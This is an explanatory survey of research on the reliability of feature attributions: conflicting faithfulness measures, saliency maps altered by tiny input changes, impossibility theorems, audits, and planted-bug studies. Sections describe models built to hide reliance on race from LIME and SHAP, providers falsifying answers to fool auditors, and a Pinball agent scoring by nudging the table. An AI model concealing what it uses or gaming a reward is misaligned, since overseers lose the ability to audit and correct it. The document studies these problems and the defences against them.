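Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity and two other common measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The other two are sufficiency, the fall in output when only the chosen features remain, and comprehensiveness, the fall when they are removed. For example, suppose that a model has three features and outputs 1 when all are present. One explanation picks feature a and the other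 picks feature b:

| Explanation | Output with only that feature | Output without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency prefers a, which achieves more by itself, while comprehensiveness prefers b, which the model misses more. Neither measure has made an error.

Sarpong and Commey advise evaluating a method with several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because it doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in an explanation's favour or how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can justify some of these choices.

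They applied this to the notices that American lenders must send to explain why they refused credit. One bank had proposed comparing possible notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley contribution of the reasons listed. The notice's form and the rules on its content supported some of the choices in this procedure but left others open, so two lenders could both try to comply and still give the same applicant different reasons.

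## Can an explanation change while the prediction stays the same?

Two models can make identical predictions and still receive different attributions because their inputs are coded differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed this by adding a constant to every input. For example, one model might compute f(x) = 2x and receive x = 1. A second model receives the same quantity with 10 added, x = 11, and computes f(x) = 2x − 20. Both models output 2 and have a gradient of 2, but gradient times input gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the first model and 11 × 2 = 22 for the second.

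Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same two numbers. Completeness holds in both cases, since the second model outputs −20 at x = 0 and 2 − (−20) = 22. The attributions differ because 0 stands for a different quantity in each model. Shifting the baseline with the data makes them match, since 0 in the first coding is 10 in the second, and 2 × (11 − 10) = 2.

Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two models are different functions of their inputs. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed another axiom, input invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a change to the inputs doesn't affect the model's predictions.

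One test used two versions of a network trained on MNIST digits. The first received images with black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1, and the second received the same images with black as −1 and white as 0. The two versions had identical weights and made identical predictions, and only the biases in their first layer differed.

| Method | Same map for both versions? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Yes |
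| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | No |
| PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the data | Yes |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

A black baseline works only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. They also made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Adding the same picture to the baseline would remove the effect, but this requires knowing how the data were prepared. A similar distortion in audio or text could go unnoticed, unlike a cat in a heatmap.

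### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the photographs too slightly for people to notice. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and computed saliency maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then compared each map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change.

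When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 50,000-pixel photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so the maps still had something in common. They also noted that the noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape.

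Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck, but the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Part of the cause is the number of input features. Suppose a model applies a curved function g to a weighted sum of its inputs, and every input moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then rises by ε times the total size of the weights. That total is 10 for 100 weights of 0.1, and 100 for 10,000 weights of 0.01, although the two weight vectors have the same length. Many invisible changes to the inputs can therefore add up to a large change in the sum, which changes the slope of g. Consistent with this, explanations were less fragile for the smaller images of the CIFAR-10 data set than for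 ImageNet photographs.

This model is too simple to account for the experiments, because all its gradients change by the same factor, which leaves their ranking the same, and its output changes too. A deep network combines many such units with different weights. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the change to an image that most affected the explanation was roughly at right angles to the one that most affected the prediction.

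They did not conclude that the methods were broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between them. This is little help to a doctor using the map to choose where to take a biopsy.

### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can choose the new map in advance. For each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, they altered 100 photographs so that VGG-16's map for each one resembled the map for another photograph. For example, a photograph of a dog received a map like that of a cat photograph. The predicted classes stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

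All the inputs that give the same output as the original photograph form a surface, much like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient always points at right angles to this surface. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends.

For the model max(a, b), a small change in the input can change the explanation without changing the prediction. The output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The inputs with an output of 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a corner, with one point on each line. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also flips, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The Shapley values barely change, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), because they depend on the effect of adding a whole feature.

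Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction can change by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance along the surface. ReLU networks have corners like the one in the example, where the curvature is infinite. On a strongly curved surface, two photographs that look alike can also be far apart along the surface, which allows a larger change.

They proposed smoothing the corners by replacing each ReLU with a function called softplus:

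softplus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx))

A large β gives almost exactly a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle curve. Their limit on the change in the gradient is proportional to β. Since max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), the same replacement works in the example:

| β | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
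| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The original network still makes the predictions, and the smoothed copy only produces the map. With β around 1, smoothing recovered the original maps from the manipulated photographs for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took more computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, though Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

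However, the map now describes a different network. In the example, β = 1 gives the two features equal gradients, although the original model returns only the larger one. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps became more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP when β was small, so some of the added stability may come from losing information about the class.

### Training networks to have steadier explanations

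Another defence is to reduce the network's curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) used the size of the network's second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, to derive a limit on how much a gradient map can change. They lowered this limit in three ways: weight decay, softplus in place of ReLU during training, and a direct penalty on the second derivatives.

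They tested the result by adding random noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values. The table gives the average correlation between the maps before and after the noise, where 1 means no change in pattern:

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained with all three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
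| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The improvement is large, but random noise is a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to change the map. Moderate settings kept accuracy about the same, while strong ones lowered it. A stable map is also not necessarily faithful. LRP had the steadiest maps on the ordinary network, but in most layers it used the alpha-beta setting, which fails to distinguish between classes.

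Later methods aim to protect the ranking of features instead of their exact scores. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes one called R2ET, and notes that calculating exact second derivatives during training takes a long time.

### Models that hide what they use

How a model is built can also make its explanations misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can rely on a protected attribute such as race while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless, because those methods query the model with unrealistic inputs. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the COMPAS records and got nearly identical results.

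*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a way to detect such models. The auditor runs the model on realistic records, then compares its output for each LIME or SHAP query with its outputs for the most similar realistic records. Frequent mismatches suggest concealment, and dropping the mismatched queries gives a corrected explanation.

On three data sets about crime and credit, the mismatch score separated all the honest models from the deceptive ones. With SHAP, honest models scored 0.00 or less and deceptive ones at least 0.12. With LIME, honest models scored up to 0.11 and deceptive ones at least 0.12, which leaves almost no margin for an auditor who doesn't already know where to set the threshold.

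The correction also worked. On COMPAS, the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model used was 0.31 for an unmanipulated model, which is low partly because that model used only one feature and the rest were tied. In the worst case of deception the correlation fell to 0.10, and the correction brought it back to 0.31. But Carmichael and Scheirer tested their check against the manipulation that Slack and colleagues had published, not one designed to evade it. Auditors also need their own realistic data.

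Other defences change the queries. Carmichael and Scheirer describe versions of SHAP and LIME that resist this manipulation by using more realistic inputs, although one of them needs experts to write rules about which inputs are possible. Conditional Shapley values also avoid unrealistic inputs, but an auditor who relied on them might wrongly conclude that an unmanipulated model uses race when it uses something correlated with race.

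Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the manipulation affected the product less than either score alone. This is weak evidence that the method works as a defence, because they did not test it against a model designed to manipulate the combined score. The products also no longer add up to the prediction.

### What an outsider can check

An outside auditor may receive only a company's predictions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how much data the auditor would need to verify the explanations. They treated an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the input. Checking the rule requires other records in that region. If the region covers half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one record in a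 million, so the auditor would need about a million records to expect one other in the region around a given input.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that such an audit needs more data as the regions shrink, and concluded that it is practically impossible in high dimensions. Their analysis covers gradient explanations and LIME but not Shapley values, which don't define a region. Passing the audit would not be enough to establish trust either, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

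An auditor who can query the model doesn't depend on the company's explanations, but still depends on its answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few false answers a company needs to hide a difference in how often two groups receive a favourable decision. With 200 people in each group, changing two answers hides a difference of one percentage point. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the queries, and the company can't tell which ones, the chance of catching at least one of the two false answers is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%.

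Companies sometimes watch what auditors look for. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam ads, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

Their remedy is to make the company answer a much larger set of queries and use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor retrieves. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, so detection is more likely. They developed the method for comparisons between groups, and it would not by itself protect LIME or SHAP, since a company could still recognise unrealistic inputs. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes another approach, in which the auditor uses prior knowledge of the task to decide which models are plausible. This works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

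*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always manipulate a query-only audit without losing much accuracy. Like Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, it recommends giving regulators more access to the model. With the weights, an auditor could compute attributions independently and check that the model gives the same answers as the one customers use. But those attributions could still mislead, since Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier work that altered a network to produce any chosen explanation map while keeping its outputs the same on realistic data. A more direct test is to change the protected attribute in realistic records, along with anything that would normally change with it, and see whether the decisions change.

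## What have impossibility theorems ruled out?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) covers a large family of methods that satisfy two desirable axioms, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It proved that for some questions about a model, these methods' scores can be no more useful than a guess. For example, correctly calculated attributions may not tell a loan applicant whether a higher income would help. Later surveys often misdescribe the result as a proof that no method can satisfy every desirable axiom.

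### Three models with the same attribution

The idea needs only one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input x = 1, and compare three models:

| Model | Formula | Attribution to x | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| B | 2x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.75) | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| C | 2x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A rises steadily. Model B rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, while model C reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, every complete method must give it a score of 1.

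The score therefore doesn't show whether raising x a little would raise the output, because it is the same in all three cases, although the output would rise in one, fall in another and stay the same in the third. Nor does a score of 0 show that a small change in x would have no effect. The model 2x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x scores 0, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.2.

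### What the theorem says

Bilodeau and colleagues treated drawing a conclusion from an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, the first hypothesis might be that the output rises when x rises slightly, and the second that it falls. A person looks at the attribution and picks one, possibly with some randomness. The test's sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second hypothesis is true, and its specificity is its chance of being right when the first is true. Each is the chance for the model on which the test does worst, among those that fit the hypothesis.

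If a person who sees a score of 1 answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is right for model A with probability p and for model B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 whatever p is. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a weighted coin gets the same total. The theorem says that sensitivity and specificity can never add up to more than 1 under these conditions:

- **The method is complete.** The baseline prediction here is the average output over a set of baseline inputs.
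- **The method is linear.** The proof needs this for models that add up separate functions of single features, where each feature's attribution must come from its own function alone.
- **The baseline has support away from the input.** Some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must contain piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments like models B and C. ReLU networks can represent these exactly.

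The proof starts with two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, then changes them farther from the input until their attributions match. Suppose the baseline is a sample of training data and one model's behavior near the input raises its average output over that sample by 0.05. Lowering that model's output by 0.25 in a distant region that holds a fifth of the sample cancels the increase. Completeness then gives the two models equal scores for that feature. Linearity allows the same construction for every other feature, so the two models end up with identical attributions.

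The second model relies on that distant region. If every baseline input lay very close to x, changes elsewhere would not affect the attributions, which would then depend only on the model's behaviour near x. The construction works without interactions between features, so the problem is separate from the one interaction indices try to solve.

Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem in the common way. They take it to show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, and infer that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. But integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, which is why the theorem applies to them. The theorem is also not about disagreement. Two methods could agree perfectly on models A, B and C and still give no information about the models' slopes.

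### Asking the model directly

Models built for a proof might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients often did about as well as random guessing at answering questions about how trained models behave.

They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. In the example, running each model at x = 1 and x = 1.1 is enough to tell all three apart. An applicant who asks only about income needs a few runs with different incomes.

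Questions about many features at once take more model runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough for ten features, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries are therefore practical for tables with few columns or questions about a few features, but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph. Twenty thousand runs is not unusually many for an attribution method, since KernelSHAP can take more for one image.

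A finite number of runs also can't rule out a narrow spike in the model's output between the tested points, so a guarantee has to assume a limit on how fast the output can change. Explanations may reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) analysed audits in which the model returns an explanation with each answer. The number of runs remained high in the worst case, but in experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average.

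### How much the theorem leaves standing

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a complete and linear method can fail for some models in a rich class, but not that it fails for all of them. If models like A and B were equally common, the attribution would be useless on average too, but if training usually produced models like A, a positive score would usually mean a positive slope. The theorem doesn't establish which is true of trained networks, so experiments are needed to find out.

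The impossibility result does not apply to linear models because their class is too small. If a model is known to be linear and a move from 0 to 1 gets a score of 1, its slope must be 1. That inference fails if the model might be B or C.

The theorems also don't rule out using attribution to measure how much a feature contributed to the output. In all three models, moving x from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1, and the attribution correctly gives that increase. Using that number to predict what happens when x moves from 1 to 1.1 is a mistake.

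The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It returns 1, −2 and 0 for the three models, which correctly describe the effect of an infinitely small change. It can still fail over any fixed distance, because the slope may change just beyond the input. Bilodeau and colleagues left open the case of conditional Shapley values. The reference distribution for these values changes with the input being explained, so the construction doesn't carry over directly.

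A more practical reply is that people rarely look at one explanation alone. Mindful Modeler's newsletter essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* points out that plotting the SHAP values of many inputs against the feature's value reproduces the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. This also reveals model B's downward slope, since with a baseline of 0 its SHAP values at x = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 are 1.4, 1.2 and 1. But such a plot relies on running the model at several points, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it gets harder to read when features interact.

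The essay argues that one harmful case doesn't show that a method does more harm than good overall, but acknowledges that nobody has a representative sample of uses to measure this. That is a fair objection to abandoning SHAP altogether, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a single explanation, such as a person refused a loan.

### When does an explanation add any information?

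Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether attributions can be used to answer a particular question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked whether an explanation gives any useful information about the model beyond the prediction itself. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

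Their definition starts with a class of models that the person considers possible. Learning the prediction at x leaves only the models that agree with it, and learning the explanation leaves only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last set is less complex than the set before it, rather than just missing a few odd models. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

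If a model is known to be linear, its prediction and gradient at one input determine it completely, but the gradient becomes uninformative if the model may also have tiny wiggles. For example, the function x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Any function in this class can be changed in a tiny region around the input to match a given gradient, without changing its values at other sampled points. The gradient can therefore be correct about an infinitely small change but provide no information about the function's value at any other input.

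Although SHAP averages the model over much of the input space, marginal SHAP values at an input x depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of other points with leaves small enough to avoid every input that shares a value with x. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees, and even for additive models whose separate parts are deep trees.

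Explanations become informative again under stronger assumptions:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients have limited size and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees with a limited depth |

The other remedy is to add a guarantee to the explanation. If a company certifies that the gradient changes only slowly within some distance of the applicant's record, the explanation is informative without a general limit on the model's curvature, as long as the model's gradients are bounded. A rule that holds throughout a region is informative for decision trees of any depth.

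Günther and colleagues doubted that current local explanations could be appropriate for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The mathematics alone does not establish this, because the definition measures whether an explanation narrows the possibilities at all, not by how much, and real models are not arbitrary functions. Some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, and Günther and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how low it must be for a gradient to be useful in practice.

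They also argue that if each SHAP explanation is uninformative, so is any collection of them, however large, which limits what a plot of many SHAP values can show. The plot for model B is useful only to someone who assumes that the curve doesn't jump about between the plotted points. This is usually reasonable for a smooth additive model, but the assumption comes from knowledge of the model, not from the SHAP values.

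*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a broader limit for explanations meant to replace the model. If complexity means the length of the shortest program that computes a function, an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same function. This does not rule out an attribution that claims only to describe one prediction.

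### Requirements that really do conflict

Some theorems do show that no method can meet a given list of requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves two. First, if features that never affect the output must score 0, attributions can't always add up to the prediction itself, with no baseline subtracted. For a model that always outputs 5, every feature must score 0, so the scores can't add up to 5. Second, completeness conflicts with requiring a score of 0 for features that have no effect near the input. Model C's output is flat around x = 1, so the score there would have to be 0, but completeness requires a score of 1.

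*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking never leaves two features tied. Suppose two columns of a table are nearly identical. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first column, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must reverse the order of the columns between the two models, while a stable ranking must keep it. Allowing ties removes the contradiction. This theorem concerns different models trained on the same data, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model.

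The third conflict affects people who want to change a decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that for some continuous models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get a good enough result by changing their features within a set distance, the attribution points in a direction that achieves such a result. It is continuous if a tiny change in the input never makes the attribution jump.

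For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x² and a person can move x by up to 2 to raise the output by at least 1. Someone above 0.75 can succeed only by moving right, so the attribution there must be positive, and someone below −0.75 can succeed only by moving left, so it must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore equal 0 somewhere in between, which indicates no change even though the person could succeed by moving in either direction. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model and fails at x = 0.

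Van Erven ran into a similar problem when a website for a Dutch railway card kept rejecting a profile picture. The researchers imitated such a check with a model that squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is 0 for every pixel, even though making the background lighter or darker would help. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods produced flat maps that didn't show the user how to fix the picture.

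Fokkema and colleagues thought that recourse should take priority over continuity when the purpose of the explanation is recourse. An explanation could also list several directions instead of one. The conflict disappears if the inputs a classifier accepts form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, but few complicated models have this property. Requiring explanations to be stable may therefore make them worse at showing people what to change.

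Recourse is also impossible when no change that the person could make would alter the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found this for 22.2% of the people refused by a logistic regression trained on home equity credit data. Any list of important features would mislead them into thinking that they could do something about the refusal. The paper proposes scoring features by how the prediction responds to changes that a person could make.

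## Have attributions helped people find bugs and biases in models?

Impossibility theorems describe worst cases, so attributions could still be useful in practice. Researchers have used heatmaps to find real flaws in image classifiers, such as reliance on a line of text in the corner of a photograph. Several teams have also run controlled experiments, planting a flaw in a model to test whether an attribution method, or a person using one, can find it. Those results are less encouraging, and they depend heavily on whether the user already suspects the flaw.

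### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were accurate on horses. For the same photograph, however, the network's LRP heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

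The heatmap only suggested that the older classifier was using the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to check. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

This is the clearest success for attribution, because the researchers didn't need to know about the tag in advance. The case was also favourable, because the tag was visible and always occupied a small area, and a second model's heatmap for the same picture showed a more sensible answer.

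Reading heatmaps one at a time doesn't work for thousands of images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. A person then inspects a few heatmaps from each group. SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse images. In one group the heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two they marked the source tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide photographs.

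SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to treat image padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the way they padded the images strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this flaw when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

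Heatmaps gave a similar hint about a network that played the Atari game Pinball. After long training, the heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network scoring by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a switch. A real pinball machine would have stopped the game after a few strong nudges.

### X-rays and hospital markers

In the best-known medical cases, researchers first noticed a problem when they tested models on data from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than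 a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays, so guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image works well. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

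To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better on data from hospitals it had trained on and worse on data from others. This experiment, which used no attributions, is the main evidence that the networks relied on differences between hospitals to make their predictions.

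Attribution played a smaller part. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, and then made class activation maps for it. Some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show which side of the body is which. The maps showed how a network could recognise a hospital, but they did not explain the pneumonia predictions. Covering the token would not have removed the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 cells in the map were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

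The maps did not reveal another difference between images. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers found a likely reason only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

Several published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. They then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over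 many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data.

The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs. They also marked the side markers, the bottom corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders, which radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suspicions by editing images:

- **Side markers:** They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.
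- **Shoulders:** The positive X-rays tended to show the shoulders at the top edge of the image. Moving the shoulders there in a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

Each change was much larger than they would expect from swapping a random patch of the same size, which they tried 1,000 times. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that pasting in any patch would have the same effect.

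They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into ones that resembled positive X-rays, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs, but also the markers and the image borders. This second, independent method of finding what distinguished the two sources agreed with the heatmaps.

In this case the researchers had a strong hypothesis before they made any heatmaps. They knew how the data had been put together and that the networks failed on other data, and Zech and colleagues had already published the warning about markers. The heatmaps helped them choose which regions to edit. DeGrave and colleagues also argued that a test at another hospital can't replace this kind of inspection, because some shortcuts work in both places. For example, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model that relied on them might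 pass the test.

Heatmaps are poorly suited to finding shortcuts that have no location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a detector can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a data set, the shortcut is present there. The detectors showed that image sharpness and contrast differed between the two classes in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Blurriness has no region of its own, like the sepia tone that LIME can't express, so a heatmap of a model that used it might highlight the lungs and give no sign of the problem.

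In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues showed people which words most influenced a text classifier. This helped people rewrite passages until the classifier made a mistake. The method took a lot of human effort and searched only for failures close to an existing passage.

### Which kinds of bug show up in a heatmap?

Published discoveries don't reveal how often people looked at heatmaps and missed a flaw. To measure that, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created four kinds of bug on purpose and examined them with 15 attribution methods:

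| Bug | How they created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Nearly the same maps as with the right labels |
| Damaged weights | Randomized the weights, starting at the top layer | With guided backpropagation and related methods, almost no change |
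| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps that often looked normal |

The attributions did best on the spurious background. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use them. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's map with an ideal one that marked only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods. It was below 0.08 for the other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained the model. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient target, based on the method's own map of the empty background.

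For mislabelled images, the maps from a network trained on the wrong label and one trained on the right label had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. This is not very surprising, because a network can use the outline of a bird whichever label the picture has, and a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not whether the label is right.

The unfamiliar images showed why judging maps by eye is risky. For the same picture, the plain gradient produced moderately similar maps for a clothing classifier and a network trained on ImageNet photographs (SSIM of 0.57), but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about zero.

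Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
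| Trained with a spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

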